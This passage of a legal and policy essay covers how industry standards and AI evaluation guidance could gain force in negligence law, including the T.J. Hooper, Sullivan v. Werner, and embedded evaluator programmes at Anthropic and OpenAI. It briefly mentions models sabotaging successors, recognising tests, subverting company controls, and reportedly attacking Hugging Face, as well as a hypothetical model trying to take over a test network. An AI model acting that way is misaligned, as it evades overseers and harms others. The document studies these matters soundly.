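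3. If no organized interest is involved, the members tend to reject major reforms that they can't evaluate. Reformers then settle for vague standards and leave the details to the courts.
4. If one organized interest dominates the drafting, it gets precise rules in its favor. It wants precision because judges then have less room to take away what it has won.
5. If powerful interests compete, each can block the other's proposals but cannot pass its own. The result is a vague standard or no change.

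In his chapter of Gold and Gordon's history, Scott describes two later revisions of the commercial code that fit the last two steps. Article 9, on loans secured by property, affects banks and finance companies most. Thirteen of the sixteen members of its study group were practicing lawyers, and most of them worked for lenders. The professors in the group, including Scott, could not get major reforms onto the agenda. The revision favored lenders, and all fifty states adopted it. The revision of Article 2, on sales, set manufacturers and software companies against consumer groups and large software buyers. After years of argument, the institute approved amendments in 2003, but no state enacted them, and the institute withdrew them in 2011.

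### How well the model fits the Restatements

Section 402A is hard to reconcile with the members' supposed reluctance to accept major change, unless it was a minor reform, as in Priest's second account. Its form fits the model better, since "unreasonably dangerous" is the kind of vague standard the model would predict in a text written by a reformer. The tobacco comment is much more specific and protects a single industry that had lobbied the reporter. That resembles the fourth step, but the link depends on the evidence about Prosser's meeting.

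In *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, Schwartz later cited the 1998 Restatement as a success for the model, which he said had correctly predicted standards "so vacuous as to retain the status quo". This is doubtful. "Reasonable" is a flexible word, but if section 2(b) had changed nothing, Omega Flex would have had no reason to ask for it, and Pennsylvania's judges would have had little reason to refuse.

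The evidence from the insurance project is mixed. Insurers and policyholders opposed each other, and on several disputed points the final text returned to existing law, as the fifth step predicts. The new rule about choosing a lawyer carelessly is vague, which also fits. But the members had voted in 2016 to keep the plain meaning presumption, a reform that judges among them had criticized, and insurers got a precise rule in section 26 despite organized opposition from the other side.

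Other scholars of commercial law disputed the model's assumptions. Peter Alces and David Frisch argued that members do not depend on the experts, since they debate drafts at length and read position papers from outsiders. They also saw no evidence that committee members represented interest groups, and thought many simply wanted better law. Charles Mooney largely agreed in *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*. Schwartz answered that no critic had found a mistake in the mathematics or offered a rival theory that predicted the outcomes equally well. He and Scott had admitted from the start that their evidence was mostly anecdotes and impressions from business law.

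The insurance dispute supports the critics, because the experts gave way to judges outside the drafting team who knew how courts read contracts. Article 9 supports Schwartz and Scott, because the only people with detailed knowledge of a technical subject may work for one side. The model is probably most useful for such subjects. It is less convincing where both sides can afford experts and many judges already know the field.

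Schwartz and Scott also suspected that ordinary legislatures would handle competing interests better. The insurance laws only weakly support this. State legislators are accountable to voters, but they used these laws to reject an entire 488-page document at the urging of one industry, while the institute had at least revised it section by section.

### The institute's project on civil liability for AI

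In October 2024 the institute's council approved a project on who should pay when AI systems cause harm. Its reporters are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes the project as limited to bodily injury and property damage, leaving out copyright, defamation and privacy.

The result will be a set of Principles, because Geistfeld thought there were too few court decisions to restate. The institute usually writes Principles as advice on good practice for institutions such as police departments. It can also address them to courts when a field has little established law, but in 2023 its leaders wrote that they had not started such a project in the past decade. With few precedents, the reporters will have to make more of the choices themselves, and judges will have less to check them against.

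The American Law Institute is still drafting its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. It has produced several drafts and lists a meeting of advisers and members on a new one for June 26, 2026. The advisers include people from the research organization RAND and the media company Warner Bros. Discovery. Relations between the institute and the industries it writes about are tense in other areas. *Tillis and Schiff Want Answers from ALI on Mass Resignations* (McDermott, 2026) reports that two US senators sent the institute's director 14 questions in February 2026 about mass resignations from its copyright project.

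The institute's public description of the AI project does not mention industry standards, but Geistfeld wants the Principles to address the "reasonably safe performance of AI systems". They will therefore probably have to deal with how a developer can show that it tested a system well enough. That depends partly on the old dispute over section 402A and the 1998 Restatement. One article featured on the institute's blog defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of large AI models. Another argues that the 1998 Restatement should not have discarded section 402A's test of what consumers expect. A developer could defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it had followed accepted testing practice, but under section 402A's test it could still be liable if the system malfunctioned in a way that ordinary users would not expect.

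## Industry standards in injury lawsuits, and what they suggest for AI

An AI developer sued for negligence may defend itself by pointing to accepted testing practice in its industry. Tort law decides when someone who causes harm must pay for it. Under the leading case, which involved tugboats, a jury may consider an industry's customary practices, but the industry does not set the standard of care.

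### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* sailed north from Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on March 8, in fair weather. A gale caught them the next day near Atlantic City, and each tug lost its last barge. Four other tugs on the same route had pulled into the breakwater. The three of their captains who testified had all heard weather reports by radio. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* owned radio sets too, but one was practically useless and the other was homemade and worked badly.

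No statute required the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* to carry radios. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), still held their owner at fault, because radios had become almost universal on coastal tugs. One captain put the share at 90 percent.

The next year an appeals court reached the same result for a different reason. Judge Learned Hand did not accept that tug owners customarily supplied radios, since only one company did so and the other captains bought their own sets. He held the owner liable anyway, because a working radio was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. He wrote, in a famous passage reprinted in Whitney's course handout *The T.J. Hooper*, that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

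Hand found "no custom at all", because some tugs had radios and some did not, though lawyers often describe the decision as overriding an industry's custom of sailing without them. He could therefore have decided the case without his best-known sentences, but other courts used them anyway. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a page in a citation database, counts 250 opinions that cite the decision, many from courts that did not have to follow it.

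Custom does not settle the question because, if it did, companies could limit their liability by all leaving out the same precaution, and the people they injured would usually have had no say in it. Courts treat most safety statutes similarly. Breaking one can be enough to prove negligence, but obeying it does not prove that a company was careful.

### Why doctors get more deference

Malpractice law requires doctors to use the skill that members of the profession in good standing ordinarily use. The patient normally needs an expert witness to establish what that skill is, so professional practice comes close to defining the standard of care. Hurwitz and Lu point out that this approach mostly applies to licensed professions that regulate themselves. A careless doctor, for example, can lose the right to practice in addition to being held liable.

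Courts have occasionally found doctors' standard practice inadequate too. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington court held ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a routine pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession's standard practice did not require one at that age.

The engineers who build AI systems don't need a license, and no professional board can bar them from working. Courts therefore have less reason than they do with licensed professions to presume that the usual practice is careful enough.

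### The survey of 107 decisions

To see how courts use standards, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability", the names of standards bodies, and terms from design-defect law. They read the results and kept 107 decisions that discussed standards in a relevant way. They sorted the decisions by the type of claim, what the standard was meant to prove, who wrote it, whom it addressed and when it appeared. They also asked whether the real dispute was about an expert's method, and whether a law gave the standard extra force.

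Their main finding, that compliance almost never wins a case and noncompliance alone rarely loses one, is close to Hand's view.

Most of the exceptions come from legislatures and regulators. A Michigan law, since repealed, generally protected makers of federally approved drugs from liability. Texas law presumes that a carmaker is not liable if it met federal safety standards, but in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) a state appeals court let the plaintiffs challenge that presumption with evidence that one of the standards was inadequate. Federal law can also block a suit entirely. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court barred a claim that would have required carmakers to use one design when a federal standard had deliberately given them a choice.

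The survey is weaker evidence than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, tort law "consistently resists" treating standards as decisive, but the methods section describes the goal as only to list questions that tend to recur. The article does not count how many decisions went each way. The sample also leaves out people who never sued because their lawyers saw that the company had followed a respected standard. Compliance may therefore protect companies more often than published opinions show.

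Hurwitz and Lu also disclose that they used ChatGPT for much of the analysis. They gave it their case summaries and outlines, asked it to look for further patterns, and had it write the first draft of the survey and the part on AI, which they revised. They asked it whether it had made anything up and told it to look for false citations, but at least one error remains. A footnote cites a case called *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which merges two unrelated cases that the article cites separately elsewhere. The main finding is probably right, because it matches a rule that courts have repeated since 1932, but a lawyer should check the descriptions of individual cases before relying on them.

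### What a standard can prove

How a standard can be used in court depends largely on what a party wants it to show. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), the Eighth Circuit let a plaintiff rely on an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard published after the company made the machine. The standard helped show that a safer design was possible, though it could not show what the company should have known at the time.

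Mississippi's highest court was stricter about using standards to show what an industry knew. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), it held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not, by itself, prove what the industry widely knew in 1974.

Industry standards most often serve as evidence that the defendant was careless or that its product was defective. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal judge in Georgia let the jury consider standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), partly because of the process ISO uses to write them. But the judge would not tell the jurors that violating a standard was automatically negligent. Violating a legal requirement can establish negligence automatically. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), the court treated an industry electrical code and the company's own rules only as evidence, but the company's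 breach of a federal permit helped establish negligence as a matter of law.

A standard can also be evidence that a company misled its customers. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal judge in Maryland allowed expert testimony that a company had advertised compliance with a standard without testing for it. The standard was relevant because the company had mentioned it in its marketing. An AI developer that advertises its safety testing could make a testing standard relevant in the same way.

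A company's internal policies carry a similar risk. The highest court in Massachusetts has treated a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence when the departure increased the danger. But just adopting a policy does not usually create a legal duty to outsiders. They normally have to show that they relied on the policy or that it made them less safe.

Compliance seems to help defendants most against claims for punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a judge rejected such a claim because the forklift met the relevant standards.

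Courts sometimes ask who wrote a standard. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin appeals court noted that an ANSI standard was voluntary and pointed to evidence that its committee might not have represented a broad range of interests. The judges who cited Sedona's early work rarely raised this question. It may come up more often in injury suits because the plaintiff has a strong incentive to find out who sat on the committee.

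### Sullivan v. Werner

In Pennsylvania, a court may bar a manufacturer from mentioning its compliance with standards at all. *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023) describes how Michael Sullivan was badly hurt when the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold collapsed under him. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place, and Sullivan argued that a user could turn them out of position by accident. The manufacturer, Werner, and the retailer, Lowe's, had an expert ready to testify that most manufacturers used this kind of pin and that the scaffold met the standards of ANSI and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

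Sullivan dropped his negligence claim during the trial, which left only his strict liability claim. The next day, the judge excluded all evidence about standards. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA. When they asked to examine a scaffold, the defense lawyers first had to cover its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

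Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the verdict in December 2023. Mundy reasoned that evidence of compliance shows nothing about the product itself and draws the jury's attention to the manufacturer's conduct, which is irrelevant in strict liability. DLA Piper (2024) adds that she relied on a 1987 precedent against such evidence, which the court had not overruled in *Tincher*, its 2014 decision on the 1998 Restatement.

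Her argument works better in theory than in this trial, where the judge had told the jurors to consider what a reasonable manufacturer would design and whether a safer substitute was available. A standard that most of the industry follows has some bearing on both questions. California has a more sensible compromise. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), its highest court allowed evidence of industry custom to show whether another design was feasible and what it would cost, but not to show that the manufacturer had been careful.

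The decision is also less secure than it looks. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* explains that only three justices supported Mundy's opinion. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, a fourth justice, Donohue (2023), agreed with the result on the record of this case, and Todd (2023) dissented, objecting to excluding such evidence in every case. Trial judges will probably keep excluding it, because the state's intermediate appeals court had also upheld the exclusion in a published opinion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) filed a brief asking the court to let juries hear about compliance.

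If Pennsylvania's courts decided that an AI model is a product, its developer might follow an evaluation standard for years and then be barred from telling the jury about it. The injured person could keep that evidence out by suing only in strict liability, as Sullivan ended up doing.

### How AI standards will probably reach juries

Railroads, carmakers and medical device companies had years of accidents before their standards matured. Governments and companies are trying to write standards for AI before a similar record of accidents builds up. Hurwitz and Lu think courts will give these standards less weight as a result, because an industry's custom is persuasive mainly when it reflects what people have learned from experience, and new AI standards cannot yet reflect much experience.

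Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect AI standards to matter first as evidence. An expert could use one to explain to a jury what competent development looks like. A plaintiff could use one to show the feasibility of a precaution such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Either side could compare a developer's public claims with the terms of the standard. Hurwitz and Lu do not expect courts to treat AI standards as defining what the law requires, or as protection for companies that comply.

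Hurwitz and Lu separate the documents by type. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard against which a company can be certified, are management documents that cover how an organization should identify risks, record decisions and respond to problems. A developer could satisfy such a standard on paper without ever testing for the danger that hurt someone. Their example is a companion app for young people whose maker has a governance process that overlooks self-harm. To prove or disprove compliance, the lawyers would also need internal records and audit trails, which would lead to more disputes over discovery.

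Much of the work on testing models themselves appears in developers' own reports, and less in mature standards. Courts tend to trust a stable engineering standard more than a document that looks like advocacy.

Frequent updates to AI systems will cause further arguments. If a developer adds a safeguard after an accident, the injured person will say it was possible all along, and the developer will object that this is hindsight. Responsibility may also be split between the company that trained the model, the one that built an app on it and the one that deployed the app. Courts have often refused to apply OSHA's rules for employers to manufacturers, and they could likewise treat a standard written for one of these AI companies as irrelevant to the others.

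The forecast rests mostly on older cases about things like ladders and forklifts, and Hurwitz and Lu concede that AI cases could turn out differently. A jury confused by the technology may decide that following a well-known framework was enough.

### Character.AI and Tesla

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a wrongful-death suit over a teenager's relationship with an AI companion. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on the company's argument that free-speech law protected its chatbot's output. The main claims continued, which left room to treat the app as a defective product. The case might have shown what safeguards a reasonable company would have built, at a time when a few firms largely determined industry practice. But in January 2026 news reports said that the parties in this and related suits had reached settlements through mediation, on undisclosed terms that still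 needed court approval. Such settlements may persuade companies to change their products, but they don't produce rulings that later judges can cite.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system, the company wanted to cite J3016, a scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE. Autopilot was only Level 2 on that scale, meaning the driver must supervise it at all times. The plaintiffs said this evidence would unfairly prejudice the jury, but the judge allowed it. In August 2025 the jury still held Tesla liable and ordered it to pay more than $240 million, though the verdict does not show what the jurors thought of the scale.

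Plaintiffs can also use the scale against Tesla. In a separate class action over its advertising for "Full Self-Driving", the court considered whether the company's claims had implied a higher level of automation than the cars provided. As in *Herrera*, the standard helps establish what the company led its customers to expect.

### Do voluntary AI standards already have legal force?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. Their argument runs as follows:

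1. *The T.J. Hooper* shows that courts require reasonable practice, even where common practice falls short of it.
2. A court would presumably regard NIST's framework as reasonable, given the institute's reputation for fairness and the wide consultation behind the text.
3. NIST's companion document on generative AI suggests that developers make a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.
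4. Leading developers have acknowledged catastrophic risks, and in 2023 they made voluntary commitments to the White House that mention NIST's framework.
5. Many of them appeared to have no such plan, so they are already breaching a duty of care.

Hurwitz and Lu would accept part of this. Both papers hold that a voluntary standard can be evidence of what a reasonable company would do, and that a developer cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying its competitors lacked it too. Kierans and colleagues also concede that such standards are "not automatically binding".

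The papers disagree about what follows when a company ignores a standard. Kierans and colleagues treat failing to make the halt plan as a breach in itself, which would make the company liable for any resulting damage. In the decisions Hurwitz and Lu collected, departing from a voluntary standard is usually one fact among many for the jury to weigh. Hurwitz and Lu's account fits the case law better. The halt plan is one suggestion in guidance that NIST describes as voluntary. NIST tells organizations to apply the guidance "as best suits their needs", so a developer could argue that it managed the same risk in another way.

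*The T.J. Hooper* also gives weak support to the stronger claim. Kierans and colleagues describe sailing without a radio as common practice, but neither Coxe nor Hand found that it was. Hand considered what a radio cost and what it could do, and did not rely on any published standard. A court that does not let industry practice settle what counts as reasonable care has little reason to let a voluntary NIST document settle it.

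Even if a court agreed that a developer should have had a halt plan, the injured person would have to prove that the missing plan caused the harm. The tugboat case had unusually good evidence of this kind. Coxe could cite the captain of the *Montrose*, who admitted that he "certainly would have gone into Breakwater" if he had heard the forecast. Someone suing an AI developer would need comparable proof that a plan would have led the company to stop before the accident. This would be much easier to prove if the expected plan specified which test results trigger a halt than if it were a general promise to stop if the risk became unacceptable.

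Kierans and colleagues are also more optimistic than Hurwitz and Lu about how far compliance would protect a developer. They recommend that NIST write more detailed templates, which they say would create a legal safe harbor for companies that follow them. On Hurwitz and Lu's account, only a legislature could create a safe harbor, by passing a law, and until then a developer that followed every template could still lose in front of a jury.

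## How guidance on AI evaluation and disclosure could gain legal force

A jury deciding whether an AI developer tested its model carefully enough would want to know what other developers do. By late 2026, the leading companies followed a fairly common routine. They published safety frameworks, policies that name the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. When they released a model, they published a report applying the framework to it. Some also let outside evaluators examine models and internal records on negotiated terms.

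METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a list of the elements these frameworks share, which it last updated in December 2025. A lawyer could use such a list to prove what is customary in the industry.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows a developer applying a framework that it wrote itself. OpenAI treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but found that none had reached that level in AI self-improvement. It then adapted safeguards to each model to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", and it also decided what was sufficient.

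Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, for example by sabotaging its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the argument. It cites an incident earlier in 2026, in which OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as a problem that arose well before there was a final model to test.

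That attack helped make outside evaluation a political issue. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on safety standards. The standards include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

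### What evaluators may see and publish

The terms on which outside evaluators worked changed quickly during 2026. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard confidentiality agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report that Anthropic had written about itself.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers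 get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but this makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project in which its staff have six weeks, from early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. OpenAI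 approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but it pays only for Transluce's computing and facilities. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

The companies' power over publication varies a good deal:

| Evaluation | What the company can do | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal team must approve the text. | METR stated this condition in the published post. |
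| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic can veto the review or redact any part. | The review states that Anthropic made no redactions. |
| METR's new arrangement with Anthropic, described by Сизов | Anthropic cannot veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. | METR can describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified. |
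| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI. | Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. |

A project's terms do not always match what was announced. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks after the October announcement. That is much broader than a few narrow categories. METR still disagreed publicly with Anthropic. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

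OpenAI's program drew more criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed allowed to interview staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

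Redactions also limit what public bodies can check. In November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted text, because the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If the text were relevant to an American lawsuit, a judge could make Anthropic produce it under a confidentiality order.

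### The guidance so far

The best-known document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, contains little on how to test a model. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models contains more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on subjects such as capability assessment.

Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which is labeled a standard and sets out the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, plans to use it to document the conditions there. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it hopes to help establish best practices for the industry. Given AEF-1, the claim that no standards exist is a little too strong, though OpenAI could fairly answer that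 one evaluators' group does not represent an industry consensus.

The Sedona Conference has a working group on AI and the law, Working Group 13, which first met in January 2025. The group does not appear to have published a commentary on how to test advanced models yet, though members may be working on one.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can write good safety standards yet, at least for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on various tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone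 tries to certify compliance. Publication would let competitors copy methods that work, scientists outside the companies join the debate, and everyone see which evaluators are good.

### Openings in current law

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

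The word "approaches" is weak enough that a developer could presumably write that it had considered a commentary and rejected most of it, much as Ontario litigants may consult Sedona Canada and then do something else. But the developer must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. A company that states in its framework that it follows a particular commentary can therefore make that commentary binding on itself, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek those penalties, but an injured person could try to use the framework in a negligence suit as evidence of the company's own safety policy.

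SB 53 also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A later litigant would at least know that the removed material existed and could ask for it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Officials there will need something to compare the developers' frameworks with, and published guidance would be an obvious choice.

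The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to adoption by rule. One version of its defense covers a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile. The company may instead follow "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework", which might one day include a private document. The defense is narrower than lawyers often suggest when they describe the act as protecting companies that follow NIST's framework. Since only the attorney general enforces the act, the defense would not protect a developer from an injured person's negligence claim.

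The Texas wording settles which edition counts, a question that Ontario's rule left open. It also lets NIST, a federal agency, change the terms of a Texas defense by publishing a new profile.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". The code appeared in July 2025, and its safety chapter normally calls for independent outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

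Signing the code does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The standards for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, have been delayed, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depend on them.

Federal law could close the American routes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to propose federal legislation overriding many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Congress would have to override it or a court would have to strike it down. Companies are still arguing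 about what new legislation should contain. According to White, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for it in early December 2026, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

No court seems to have used guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities to decide what legal duty a developer owed. The closest example is probably the Tesla case in which the jury heard about a scale of driving automation, but that scale classifies what a car's software does and doesn't measure how safely the software does it.

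### A hypothetical: from a commentary to a statute

The following case is invented. In 2027 a group of lawyers, evaluators and company engineers publishes a commentary on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. It recommends that developers test each model with its safeguards switched off before their own staff start using it. It also recommends that developers record how many attempts the testers made, keep the transcripts, and publish the terms on which any outside evaluator worked. In 2028 criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient whose treatment was delayed sues the developer for negligence.

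**Publication.** The drafters might never agree, or they might agree only that testing should be "appropriate", which gives an expert witness no standard to measure a developer's testing against. Schwartz and Scott's model predicts such vagueness when powerful interests compete.

According to the developer's published report, the model failed in all 300 attempts to take over a test network. The patient's expert points out that this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is still 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 100, and criminals can try thousands of times. The expert adds that the testers left the safeguards on, contrary to the commentary.

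The case may not get this far, because the judge could decide that the criminals' conduct, not the developer's, was the legal cause of the harm. The judge could also exclude the expert under *Daubert* if nobody has measured how well such tests predict real attacks. If the developer released the model before the commentary came out, its lawyers will argue that the commentary cannot show what the developer should have known.

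**The discovery order.** The patient asks for the test transcripts and an outside evaluator's unredacted report. The judge cites the commentary as evidence that careful developers keep such transcripts, rejects the claim that producing them is an unusual burden, and orders the developer to hand over both in confidence. The developer could defeat the request by showing that the material would help attackers and has little bearing on the case. The request would also yield no transcripts if the developer had deleted them before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit. If the order survives but the court seals it, other judges cannot learn from it.

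In a settlement, the developer pays the patient and promises to follow the commentary in future. Lawyers for other developers will probably advise their clients to follow it too if the terms become public, but the commentary gains little influence if they stay confidential. Developers have most reason to settle when they expect to lose, so written opinions may come disproportionately from cases in which the developer had a good defense.

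A state legislator could propose a law that protects developers who follow the commentary. Victims' lawyers may oppose the protection, and developers may oppose the testing it requires. Legislators may also be reluctant to let a private group write the law. Even if the bill passes, Congress may override it. The bill also has to specify whether a later edition of the commentary changes the legal duty.

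The discovery order is the easiest step to imagine, because only one judge has to find the commentary useful. The process would most likely stop at the settlement. But the steps need not come in this order. Ontario made its rule in the same year that the Sedona Canada Principles appeared, and California's law already refers to best practices that nobody has fully written down.

### Are there enough cases?

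Judges had many chances to cite Sedona because they deal with discovery disputes constantly. Serious AI accidents may be rare, which would give courts fewer chances to cite guidance on AI evaluation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Incidents on that scale should never be common enough to build up a body of case law. Some of the harms that worry Apollo would happen inside a company, where there may be no outside victim who could sue. When somebody does sue, the parties may settle, as they did in the Character.AI cases.

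Less dramatic lawsuits could fill part of the gap. Users already sue over companion apps, and authors and publishers over copyright. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. Judges in such cases must decide what records a developer should keep and how much of its testing it must reveal, and a commentary could answer both questions. NFPA 921 likewise gained much of its authority in ordinary insurance disputes.

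This reply works better for disclosure than for the tests themselves. A judge who orders a company to produce its records in a copyright case learns nothing about whether its tests for biological weapons risks were sound. If courts often cite a commentary's advice on keeping records, a later judge might wrongly assume that courts had scrutinized its advice on testing for those risks just as closely.

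### Can drafters keep up?

A Sedona commentary takes at least eighteen months. If Working Group 13 had started one on evaluator access at its first meeting, it could have finished in July 2026, but the terms it described would already have been going out of date. Anthropic gave up its right to veto METR's reports three months later, and OpenAI announced its own program a month after that.

Test methods are unstable too. METR warned in June that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on software tasks depended heavily on how it processed the results. A commentary that fixed a processing method in 2026 could lead to misleading results for a later model. Fixing the exact test questions would be worse, because developers could train their models to pass.

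Drafters can sometimes move faster, as the NFPA 921 committee did with its emergency amendment on dog evidence. But a hurried text gets less outside review, and outside review is one of the main reasons for a judge to trust guidance.

Drafters can also leave out whatever will go out of date. SWGDAM's 2015 guidelines, which set no pass mark, were still helping prosecutors in 2026. But an AI commentary that vague would require little of developers. Disclosure rules, however, can be both precise and durable, because whichever test was used, a reader will want to know how many attempts the testers made, what the company refused to show them and what it redacted.

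### When an evaluation passes for a standard

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that even a well-run test is not a standard. They start from NIST's definition of a documentary standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognized body. In most fields, people first agree on the standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, Abdu and Jacobs write, evaluations "precede and, rhetorically, replace agreed-upon standards". A company designs a test, publishes the score, and benefits from the trust people place in standards without following the procedures that earn that trust.

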